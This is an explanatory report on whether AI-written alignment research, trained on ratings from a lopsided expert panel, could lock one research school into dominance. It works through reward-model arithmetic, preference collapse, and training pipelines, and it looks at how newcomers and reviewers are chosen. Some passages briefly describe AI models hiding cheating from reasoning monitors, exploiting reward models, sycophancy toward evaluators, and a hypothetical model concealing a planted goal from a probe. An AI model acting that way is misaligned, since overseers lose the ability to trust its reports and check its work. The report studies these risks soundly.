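# Paradigm lock-in when AI-produced alignment research shapes its future raters

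## What is the feedback loop, and what would count as lock-in?

Alignment research develops ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. AI systems have begun to do some of this research. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published results from automated researchers tasked with finding methods to counter ten kinds of alignment failure. The systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each, and giving the systems human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

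Benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a numerical score, settled that contest. A lot of alignment research has no such test. Experts have to judge whether an argument about future systems is sound, or which line of work to fund next year, and they may be wrong in ways they can't see. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such work hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for a good answer and which people make systematic errors in judging. A developer who wants an AI system to do this work has to train it on experts' opinions, or train it on something easier and hope the skill carries over.

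Paradigm lock-in is a worry about the first option. Alignment experts disagree about what good work looks like. If most of those who supply the opinions belong to one camp, the AI system may mostly produce that camp's research. People who learn the field from that research, and models trained on it, then supply the next round of opinions. After enough rounds, one camp could dominate for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

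### Schools of alignment research

A school here is a group of researchers who share assumptions, methods and standards of good work. Alignment has many schools, and the boundaries between them are unclear. The annual survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises some 800 links into a list of lists. Three schools are enough to follow the argument.

The first group runs experiments on current models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, citing the finding that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning hides its cheating without removing it.

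Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Some members of this school want a complete account of the mechanism, while others apply lightweight tools to concrete safety problems, as the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website describes in *Pragmatic interpretability*. Carlsmith counts the analysis of a model's internal circuits as empirical research, so he would draw the border between these two schools differently, or not at all.

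Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical school, use mathematics and philosophy to ask what an agent is, or how a system should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. Carlsmith classes much of this as "conceptual" research, meaning work that people must judge mainly by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle the matter in time. One reason for wanting more theory, according to *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, is that developers will immediately use the first powerful systems to build the second generation, and techniques that suit only today's models may not keep up.

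In Carlsmith's experience, some people think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant.

They would disagree, for example, about whether the following hypothetical paper is good evidence that developers could catch a more capable model hiding its goals. In the paper, researchers trained a present-day language model to pursue a secret goal. They then built a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and it flagged the secret goal in 95 of 100 test conversations. An empirical researcher might give the paper nine out of ten because it tests a clear claim quantitatively and anyone can rerun the experiment. An interpretability researcher who wants full explanations might give it five. The probe's output correlates with the secret goal, but nobody has shown how the model computes that goal, so nobody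 can say when the probe will stop working. A theorist might give it two because the researchers planted the goal themselves, in a model too weak to notice or evade the probe, and the dangerous case differs on both points.

The paper and the scores are made up, but they illustrate a real disagreement. It is why Carlsmith, when discussing AI systems that would match the best human experts, has to ask whose opinion decides who those experts are.

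### One turn of the loop

A rater is a person or a model whose judgement of research quality serves as a training signal. Human raters are too slow and expensive to supply all the judgements that training needs. Developers therefore train a separate model, called a reward model, on research that raters have scored, so that it can predict the score a rater would give to research no rater has read.

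In reinforcement learning, the model being trained makes many attempts at a task, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the trained model's internal parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The resulting AI system, which goes on to produce research, is the research model. No step in the procedure checks whether a piece of research is true, so truth affects the scores only as far as the raters were able to recognise it.

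Now suppose that a research group has ten raters. Seven do empirical work on current models and three work on agent foundations.

1. **Ratings train a reward model.** The ten raters score 2,000 research proposals. Proposals for experiments on current models come out higher on average, because seven of the ten raters like that sort of thing. The reward model picks up whatever features predict a high score. Some are signs of care that both schools respect, and some are just the habits of the larger school.
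2. **The reward model trains a research model.** Proposals and papers that look like good empirical work score well, so the research model comes to produce more of them. Carlsmith uses the word sycophancy for AI output that plays to the biases and flaws of an evaluation process. Here the bias is a school's taste.
3. **The papers fill the literature.** The group's staff used to write 20 papers a year. The research model writes 500, most of them empirical.
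4. **Newcomers, reviewers and new reward models learn from that literature.** Students who join the field next year read mostly those papers. Reviewers compare new submissions with them. The group builds its next reward model on top of a language model whose training text includes them. Two of the three theorists leave the panel, the group hires two of the new students in their place, and both turn out to be empiricists. The panel now stands at nine to one, and the first step begins again.

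Nobody in this story acts in bad faith. The theorists lost no argument, and no editor turned their papers away.

Lock-in would also be hard to notice from inside. *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (2025) found that instructions could lead ChatGPT to score sociology articles by their school of thought, whether they set the model against a named school or only described one and valued it less. ChatGPT's written reports never seemed to give the school as the reason for a score. The researchers wrote the preference into the prompt, so the result doesn't show that training on lopsided ratings would have the same effect. It does mean that a group could read every justification its AI raters wrote and find no sign of a preference that was affecting the scores.

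### Who has raised the worry

Several authors have described parts of this loop. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* sums up the "garbage-in garbage-out" concern that people who train an AI system to do research they can't do themselves will get their own bad opinions back. This concern covers the first two steps. Grading research is easier than writing it, but perhaps not by much. In 2021 people in the field could not tell whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two of its best-known figures, was right about how abruptly AI would take off, even though both argued at length in public.

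The later steps appear in writing about science in general. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a closed loop in which AI systems write, review, accept and cite papers, and asks how a university should assess a doctoral student whose abilities developed in such an environment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model a similar loop as a mathematical game. Authors choose between research aimed at acceptance and exploratory research, and reviewers choose between a quick look at surface signals and a careful check. Low-effort papers add to the reviewers' workload, which makes the quick look more tempting and gives authors more reason to write for it. Under some conditions the game has two stable outcomes, and which one a community reaches depends on where it starts and how fast each side adapts.

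That game is a theoretical model with illustrative numbers, in which carelessness spreads. A school of thought could spread even if every reviewer checked every paper thoroughly, because the reviewers would be applying that school's standards.

Bowkis and colleagues come closest to describing this loop in alignment research. They warn that shared reward models, reviewer biases and frameworks will make the errors of automated research correlated. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop for beliefs in general, in which language models learn people's opinions and feed them back. Searches turned up no source that describes all four steps together for schools of alignment research. The whole loop is therefore a conjecture, though each part has had some study, mostly in other settings.

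### Paradigms and schools

Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present use in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is a model piece of work that later researchers imitate, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. This work suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and people judge solutions against it.

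A school is smaller than a paradigm in the wide sense. On Kuhn's account, before a field has a paradigm, rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. One school may then solve problems that all of them recognised, so impressively that members of the others join it and its way of working becomes the field's. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* notes that some researchers already regard mechanistic interpretability as past its pre-paradigm stage, and proposes testing the field of alignment as a whole by training AI researchers on the existing work and seeing how well they do. The loop would spoil that test if one school supplied both the training material and the graders, because good marks would then show only that the AI system had learned that school's standards.

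Kuhn held that ordinary science makes progress only when its members are strongly committed to what they share, so he did not think dominance was a defect. In his account, the winning school first has to solve a problem that its rivals also wanted to solve. The empiricists' majority in the invented research group is a problem because it grew through hiring instead, from seven raters to nine.

### Four states that look alike

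A survey ten years from now might find that nine in ten alignment papers come from the empirical school. The field could have reached that point in several ways.

A school of alignment research might have earned agreement because its methods predicted failures in new models that theorists had said those methods would miss, and the theorists changed their minds. This agreement is justified, and it lasts as long as the evidence supports it.

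Researchers might instead have moved into the area because it was popular with their friends, funders and favourite conferences. A fashion like this can end without anyone refuting the ideas behind it. People get bored or something newer comes along, and the area's share of research falls back.

Homogenization means a fall in the variety of questions, methods or conclusions, whatever the cause, so the term describes the survey's finding without explaining it. It can accompany justified agreement or fashion. It can also happen while every school keeps its share, for instance if they all start running their studies on the same two models.

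Lock-in here means that one school of thought stays dominant even when evidence against it arrives. Qiu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any set of ideas that is dominant and persistent. The narrower meaning suits research better, since a correct theory should also be dominant and persistent.

To establish lock-in, we therefore have to see how the field responds when the dominant approach fails. A count of papers isn't enough, however lopsided. Suppose a model passes every test the empirical school has devised and then deceives its users anyway. If the agreement was justified, the school loses some of its standing and other approaches gain. Under lock-in, raters mark down papers that treat the failure as a deep problem, the research model writes fewer of them, and the standard explanation becomes that somebody ran the tests badly.

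Scientists in healthy fields also do some of this. Kuhn thought that scientists normally ignore anomalies or explain them away, and that a crisis comes only when especially troublesome ones accumulate. For some years, a locked-in field could therefore look the same from outside as a healthy one that is slow to respond to anomalies.

### What lock-in would require

The feedback loop needs every link to work, and each could fail without anyone trying to break it. The reward model might learn mainly what the schools agree on, such as proper controls and honest reporting, so the majority's preferences would hardly affect the research model. The developer might train on benchmarks alone. Few people might read the 500 papers. Newcomers might even react against them, since researchers have long made their names by attacking the dominant school.

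The links also have to compound. For a takeover, each turn of the loop has to leave the raters more one-sided than the last, and by enough to outweigh whatever pulls them back, such as raters who learned the field elsewhere. The invented panel went from seven-to-three to nine-to-one because both new raters were empiricists. If the group had hired one from each school, the panel would be at eight to two. If it had hired two theorists, the panel would be back at seven to three, and a loop that did this every year would preserve the majority without enlarging it.

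Last, lock-in requires that correction fail, which is more likely for some schools than others. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging research that experiments can test, and a weak one where they have only argument to go on. So if the empirical school takes over, people would probably still catch errors in single papers. But choosing among research directions is one of the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues list. A school could get every experiment right and still be wrong about what the results imply for more capable systems, and further experiments on current models might never reveal the mistake.

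## How does a reward model turn a majority of raters into a larger majority of research?

A research model trained by the standard method on ratings from seven empiricists and three theorists can produce output that is much more than 70% empirical. This results from arithmetic that applies wherever raters are split, in any field.

### From comparisons to rewards

The invented panel gave each proposal a mark. Developers more often show a rater two outputs and ask which is better. To turn a pile of such choices into a score for each output, they usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives every output a number r, its reward, and sets the chance that a rater picks output A over output B at

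P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If a fraction p of the choices go to A, the difference that fits them is the logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 60% of raters belong to school A and 40% to school B, every rater always picks their own school's paper, and the papers are otherwise equally good. School A's papers then win 60% of the comparisons, so the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the reward difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. An even split would give a difference of zero.

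So far the reward model hasn't exaggerated anything. Anyone who knows the 0.405 can work backwards to the 60%.

### How training enlarges the majority

The developer now trains the research model to earn high rewards. If reward were all that counted, the highest-scoring research model would write only school A's papers, because each earns 0.405 more than a paper from school B. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the same effect with an even closer vote in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and the reward model records this correctly, a model that only maximises reward will give that answer every time.

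Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They do this mainly because reward models make mistakes, and a research model that drifts far enough will end up exploiting them. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two schools, let q be school A's share of the output and q₀ its share before training. Training then looks for the q that maximises

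q × (r_A − r_B) − β × [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

Shifting a little more output from B to A gains the reward difference. It costs β times the amount by which the log odds of A have already risen. At the optimum the gain and the cost are equal, so

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Putting in the Bradley-Terry difference gives

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

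This is the step that enlarges the majority, because it raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, the amplification exponent γ. If the output starts evenly split between two schools and 60% of raters belong to school A, then with β = 1 the new odds are 1.5 and school A gets 60% of the output, the same as its share of the raters. With β = 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and school A gets about 98%.

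The second value of β is the realistic one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1, which puts γ between 10 and 100. The table shows school A's share of the output at the optimum, starting from equal shares.

| Comparisons that school A wins | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
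| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

At γ = 10, the panel of seven empiricists and three theorists would get about two theory papers in every 10,000.

Developers still have a good reason to want a large γ. The exponent acts on every preference that most raters share, including their preference for sound work. If raters pick the plan with a proper control condition in 60% of comparisons, perhaps because the other raters read too fast to notice it, the developer wants the research model to include the control nearly always. The same β applies to both this preference and the preference for a school.

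The formula also applies only to choices left to the research model. If somebody asks it for a theorem, it will presumably try to write one. The majority's taste matters most when the request is open, such as "what should we study next?"

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually disregards the preferences of a minority. The RLHF in their title is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described. Their main concern is the "old odds" in the formula. If the raters are evenly split, the reward difference is zero, and the research model keeps the mix it started with. A model that began by writing 90% empirical work stays at 90%, even though half of its raters are theorists. If the starting model never writes a certain kind of paper, the old odds are zero, and no finite reward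 will make it start. They stress that this happens even with a perfect reward model.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the effect in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For random pairs of answers to the same prompt, the starting model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were spread much more evenly. The starting model would therefore dominate the result for many pairs. But these extreme probabilities may have little to do with opinions. A long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain some of the pattern.

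Slocum and colleagues look at the exponent instead. They point out that the penalty both keeps the trained model close to the starting model and keeps its outputs varied. Since β controls both effects, a developer who lowers it to make the ratings count for more also loses variety. They trained a model on human preferences and asked it for very short stories about a doctor and a relative. The stories kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

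β determines whether the starting model or the raters' majority has more effect on the final mix of papers. Suppose the starting model writes 20% of its papers in the style of school A, and 60% of raters prefer that style. With β = 1, school A's share rises to 27%, so the mix still depends largely on the starting model. With β = 0.1, it rises to 94%, and the raters' majority has far more effect than the starting model. At the values of β that Slocum and colleagues consider usual, the composition of the rater panel should therefore matter more than the starting mix, unless that mix is very lopsided.

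One of their examples carries over well to research. Among the solutions raters preferred for a hard geometry problem, 60% use synthetic geometry, which reasons from figures and theorems, and 40% use coordinates. The problem needs coordinates. A model trained in the standard way may try synthetic geometry repeatedly without solving it, while a model that kept the 60/40 mix would soon try coordinates. In geometry, someone can at least check that the answer is wrong, which may be harder in alignment research.

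Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two separately adjustable parts, one for closeness to the starting model and one for variety. At one setting, the raters' odds have an exponent of 1, which gives each side its proportional share. But their models did best somewhere between that setting and the standard one, and quality fell as they increased variety further. They suggest this is partly due to noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data they used, and researchers think much of this was random error. Where disagreement is error, amplifying the majority's preference filters it out, as a majority vote would.

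So whether a large γ does harm depends on why the raters disagree. If three theorists on the panel misread a few plans, it's good that training overrides their ratings. But training overrides their ratings just as thoroughly if they disagree because they have a different view of what would make a powerful system safe.

### Why a real γ is hard to know in advance

The identity γ = 1/β holds at the optimum, for rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Real training departs from both conditions.

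Training stops before the optimum because developers run a limited number of steps, and they often stop early on purpose. Xiao and colleagues consider early stopping a partial remedy for the bias, but not a complete one, because training still moves the model toward a biased target. A research model moving from 50% toward 98% might stop at 65% or at 95%.

Reward scales also vary. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so β means little without knowing the scale. If each rater on the panel of ten marks proposals out of ten, giving nine to their own school's and two to the other's, empirical proposals average 6.9 and theoretical ones 4.1. If the developer uses those averages as rewards with β = 1, the difference of 2.8 gives empirical work 94% of the output. Pairwise comparisons by the same raters with the same opinions would have given it 70%.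 A developer choosing between marks and comparisons would therefore be setting the balance between schools without realizing it.

The raters may also be less partisan than the example assumes. Suppose school A still has 60% of the raters, but each rater picks their own school's paper only 55% of the time. School A's papers then win 51% of comparisons and, with γ = 10, make up 60% of the output. If each rater picks their own school's paper 80% of the time, school A wins 56% of comparisons and gets 92% of the output. Because the result depends so heavily on how loyal raters are, the table's figures are not forecasts.

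It is better to treat γ as something to measure after a run:

γ = (ln new odds − ln old odds) / ln(raters' odds)

If 60% of the raters belong to school A, and training raises the share of a research model's papers written in that school's style from one half to three quarters, γ is about 2.7. Calculating γ requires the share of raters from each school and a count of papers by school before and after training. Researchers did not collect these figures in the experiments closest to alignment research.

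### A model trained to plan alignment experiments

Ye and Benton (2026) come closest to this situation in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to write plans for alignment experiments. They used about 360 research proposals from two programmes that bring people into the field, ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) and the Anthropic Fellows Program, with about 300 for training and 60 for testing. For each proposal, Haiku had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, detailed enough that someone could carry it out in about a week.

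A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the plans in place of a human expert. It wrote a report on each plan and scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 stood for a plan a median alignment researcher might write and 100 for one from a world-class researcher. Training directly on these scores used on the order of 100,000 graded plans and raised the scores by 18 points.

Ye and Benton mainly wanted to know how far a developer can get with fewer expert grades by training on a cheaper reward model that imitates the expert. Their first attempt used Haiku itself as the reward model, with the grading instructions written for Opus. The expert's score rose at first and then fell, even as the reward model kept giving higher marks. This is over-optimization, in which the model under training finds outputs that the reward model scores highly but the expert does not. At its peak, the expert's score had recovered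 39% of the 18-point gain.

Giving the reward model a scoring guide derived from the expert's comments did no better, at about 35%. Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's full written assessments, and repeating this with fresh assessments as training went on, recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the expert grades. In a parallel experiment on short stories, Ye and Benton also tried a reward model that learned only the expert's numerical grades, without the reasons. Over-optimization set in within 200 training steps after every update.

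The way the direct training ended matters most for lock-in. Ye and Benton report that further training led to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs converge on a few patterns. They stopped the runs by hand, based on how bad the collapse had become, so the 18-point gain comes from a stopping point they chose partly because the plans were becoming too alike.

The formula predicts something like this. Ye and Benton used no penalty for moving away from the starting model in the short-story runs, so the optimum was to write only the highest-scoring kind of story. They don't report β for the Haiku runs. Both sets of runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's spread. If eight plans differ only in their school,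 a one-point gap between the schools therefore pushes the model about as hard as a thirty-point gap. A judge with only a slight preference can move the research model a long way if it applies that preference consistently.

None of this shows one school displacing another, because the proposals were all empirical from the start. Haiku's instructions described its work as empirical alignment research, and Opus's instructions were to grade as an expert in that field. A theorist's most useful reply to some of the proposals might have been that no experiment of this kind could settle the question, but the task did not allow that reply. There was also only one expert, so there was no majority or minority. The plans may have converged on a favourite layout or on a favourite kind of experiment, and only convergence on a kind of experiment would be relevant to whether one school displaces another.

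The study shows that a developer can cheaply train a judge's taste in alignment research into another model, and that the judge can itself be a model. Opus supplied the training signal and also measured the gain, so the 18 points show that Haiku learned what Opus rates highly. They don't show whether alignment researchers would rate the plans higher or learn more by running them. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for real experts, and they ran each method only once or twice.

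### Learning taste from citations

A developer could let a whole scientific community vote instead of choosing a panel. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million preprints, they built 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as the better one. About 83% of the pairs came from physics. They trained a family of models, called Scientific Judge, to predict the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates.

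The version with 30 billion parameters improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on held-out pairs, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. A guess counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper whichever one came first. The training also improved results on other measures of esteem. On pairs of submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the 30-billion-parameter version's agreement with the reviewers' scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%.

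The 88.5% accuracy on ICLR papers was measured on papers about which reviewers broadly agreed. To get clean test pairs, Tong and colleagues dropped the half of the papers on which reviewers' ratings varied most, then kept only the best- and worst-rated tenths of the rest. This test would tend to exclude a paper that one school loves and another dismisses.

Next they trained an idea generator, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up research for a given paper. The judge was the 4-billion-parameter version, which had reached 77.3%, not the 30-billion one. For each of 4,000 recent, highly cited papers, the generator wrote eight ideas, the judge compared every idea with every other, and an idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three large language models then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of its untrained version, answering the same question the judge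 had answered in training, which was which paper would get more citations. By majority vote, they preferred the trained generator's idea in 81.5% of cases for the larger generator and 76.5% for the smaller.

This design can enlarge a majority before the generator's training begins. A pair of papers with 60 and 40 citations gets the same label as a pair with 600 and 40, and training rewards the judge only for naming the winner. Suppose that papers in one style get more citations than comparable papers in another in 60% of pairs, and that nothing else in the abstracts helps predict the winner. The judge does best by naming the first style every time. The generator then trains on verdicts that favor that style in 100% of these pairs, although the community favored it in only 60%. The generator's penalty was also very light, at β = 0.001, although that figure isn't comparable with the ones above,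 because the rewards were win rates and training made only one pass through the papers.

Tong and colleagues judge the generator by its win rates, which don't measure whether its ideas became more alike. A generator that proposed the same fashionable method for every paper could win most of its comparisons. They list better recognition of "distinctive and diverse research ideas" as future work and warn that citations may carry biases across fields and topics. Matching papers by subfield removes the advantage of working in a big field, but a big school of thought within a subfield still has more members to cite one another. Scholars have long debated whether citations follow merit or fashion.

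### What one score for everybody hides

A pooled reward model, trained on everyone's ratings together, assigns one score to each output. If 60% of ratings favour A, each rater may find the choice hard and lean slightly towards A, or the raters may be split into two camps, one of which would never pick A. The reward difference is 0.405 in both cases, so training on it has the same effect. If every rater leans slightly towards A, a research model that writes 98% A won't disappoint any of them much. If the raters are split, four in ten lose nearly all the research they think is worth doing.

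Pooling raters' preferences also reduces the share of compromise work. Suppose six of ten raters rank empirical papers first, mixed papers second and theoretical papers last, and the other four rank them in the opposite order, so nobody ranks mixed papers last. The best Bradley-Terry fit to all their pairwise choices places the three kinds at equal intervals of about 0.27. With γ = 10 and equal starting shares, the output is then about 93% empirical, 6% mixed and under 1% theoretical. Mixed papers nearly vanish, though they might have helped the two schools settle their argument.

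In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 real requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then a separate small idea generator on each reward model. This let them test how well a reward model trained on one rater's scores predicted another rater's choices between pairs of ideas.

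| Choices to predict | Trained on the same rater | Trained on the other PhD researcher | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Second PhD researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 53.0% | 45.8% |

Random guessing would get about half of these right, so the reward model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted the second researcher's choices worse than chance. The language models, by contrast, were nearly interchangeable in some cases. The reward model trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Haiku's choices 90.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the one trained on Haiku's own ratings. Some of the gap between people and models may come from the procedure. The models gave seven separate scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, while the people gave one overall rating, and the reward models for the two groups received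 different background material. Two people are also a very small sample. Still, if a developer had pooled these five raters with equal weight, three similar language models would have outvoted two people who mostly agreed with each other, and the people's preferences would have looked like noise.

The personal generators worked to some degree. The judges compared the generators' ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older and much larger model. The first PhD researcher chose their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce 19 or more about one time in ten, so the human result is weak. The three language models chose their own generator's ideas in 57% to 68% of 76 pairs each. When they compared their own generator with one trained for another language model, they picked the other generator's idea in at most 37% of cases. Gu and colleagues were testing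 whether ideas fit a person's taste, and their results don't show how varied the ideas were.

Personal taste was only part of the reward. Another model marked every idea down for faults in faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. When Gu and colleagues removed these checks from Terra's generator, Terra preferred the full version in 69 of 76 pairs, compared with 51 of 76 when they removed Terra's personal reward model instead. For this rater, general standards of quality seem to have mattered more than individual taste. Such standards need not favour any school, but the schools disagree about what is significant, and one model judged significance for all five raters.

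The method would give each rater on the panel of ten their own reward model and research model. If each research model wrote the same number of papers, all in its rater's style, the output would be 70% empirical and 30% theoretical, so γ between the schools would be 1. Training would still concentrate each rater's tenth of the papers on that rater's favourites. The method would also require a lot of work from the raters, since each PhD researcher had to rate 2,000 ideas. And it would only reproduce the panel's composition, so a panel of nine empiricists and one theorist would get nine empirical papers for every theoretical one.

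## How does today's research shape the people and models that rate tomorrow's?

For one school of alignment research to take over, the work that a lopsided panel of raters rewards has to change who sits on the next panel or how its members judge. This could happen through the people who enter the field, the AI tools that human reviewers use, or AI models that act as raters. Most of the evidence on AI tools and AI raters comes from machine-learning conferences, and the researchers who collected it did not look at alignment papers separately.

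### How people enter the field

Alignment is a small field. In September 2025, by rough estimates, about 620 people worked full-time at organisations doing technical AI safety research, a category somewhat wider than alignment. About 120 worked at interpretability organisations, 100 at organisations that evaluate models, and eight at agent foundations organisations. The split is crude because each organisation gets one label, so everyone counted at Anthropic falls under interpretability. The count also omits academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. But even if the true number for agent foundations were five times as high, it would be under 7% of the total.

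In a field of this size, one training programme can quickly change the mix of schools of thought. MATS, the fellowship that supplied some of Ye and Benton's research proposals, says it has had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Fellows spend about three months on a project with a mentor. In 2026 MATS began moving to three cohorts a year. If each cohort had about 120 fellows, as the summer 2026 one did, it would train about 360 people a year, more than half the estimated size of the technical field in 2025. Not all of them would do technical work, and some would leave the field.

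The mentors' employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Much of the technical work at these organizations consists of experiments on current models or studies of their internals. Theorists can also enter the program, since MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists theory as one of seven tracks for winter 2027, though the number of places in each track would be more informative.

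MATS made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applications in its summer 2026 selection, according to an unsigned web analysis that may not be the programme's own. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria, and about 600 went on to mentors, who ranked those applying to work with them.

On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics was a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total. The formula also multiplied the research-skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the work directly, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with 80 out of 100 on everything would score 80 with direct experience and 64 with distant experience.

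These rules are sensible for matching people with mentors who run experiments, but they also favor applicants who already work the way the mentors do. Language models rated the applications at this stage, before any mentor had seen them.

The same analysis reports a survey of alumni from 2025. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The page's summary ranks connections above skills, but its table shows the reverse. Alumni who are doing well were probably more likely to answer. The references and CVs matter most for the loop because they pass on one mentor's judgement to the next employer. Some newcomers also go through this kind of selection more than once. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships in the field, 139 had done another.

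Grants could concentrate the field in the same way, but searches turned up no breakdown of grants by research agenda for 2025 or 2026.

### Choosing raters from those who succeed

A developer hiring expert raters would presumably look for publications, good references and jobs at respected organisations. Large conferences already recruit reviewers in a similar way. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers, some of whom were required to review because they had submitted papers themselves. Under that rule, a school of thought that sends more authors to the conference also supplies more of its reviewers.

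However, the rule counts people, so a research model that writes 500 papers doesn't add a reviewer. The extra papers change the next panel only if they help their human co-authors get jobs and reputations, or persuade newcomers who read them.

There is fair evidence that this route affects who enters the field, but little good evidence that it changes their views. A few programmes and about a hundred mentors select many of the newcomers. But nobody seems to have measured fellows' views on what counts as good research before and after training, and a fellow who joins an empirical mentor may already have preferred empirical work. About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, so the programme also produces people who set their own direction. There is no evidence yet on how much AI-produced research newcomers read or whether it changes their standards.

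### Reviewers who use AI

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his paper. In November 2025 he offered a bounty to anyone who would check all the reviews for ICLR 2026, and Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, took up the offer. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half of all reviews showed some use of AI. There were about 75,800 reviews in total, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which cites a report in *Nature*.

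Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI text, but its detector probably doesn't mistake much unaided human writing for AI text. When Emi applied the same detector to reviews from 2022, it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. However, some reviewers may think of the criticisms themselves and ask a model to write them up, and Kim and colleagues cite tests in which detectors often labelled such reviews as AI-written. The 21% figure is therefore better evidence of AI writing the reviews than of AI judging the papers.

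Emi thinks reviewers are using AI to judge papers as well as to phrase their reviews, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. If reviewers were only using AI to phrase their own opinions, he argues, the average scores should be the same. But lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, which would produce the same pattern.

Randomized trials avoid this problem. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had an AI system comment privately on randomly chosen reviews (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, 26.6% were changed, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them clearer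 and more informative.

A single AI system, at about 50 cents a review, reached over 40% of the reviews at a major conference and got roughly one reviewer in six to change something. If such a system favored one school of research, it could spread that school's preferences efficiently. But Thakkar and colleagues designed theirs to improve the points reviewers had already made, without suggesting new ones, and they didn't show it the scores. The trial doesn't show whether reviewers would have taken advice about which research questions matter.

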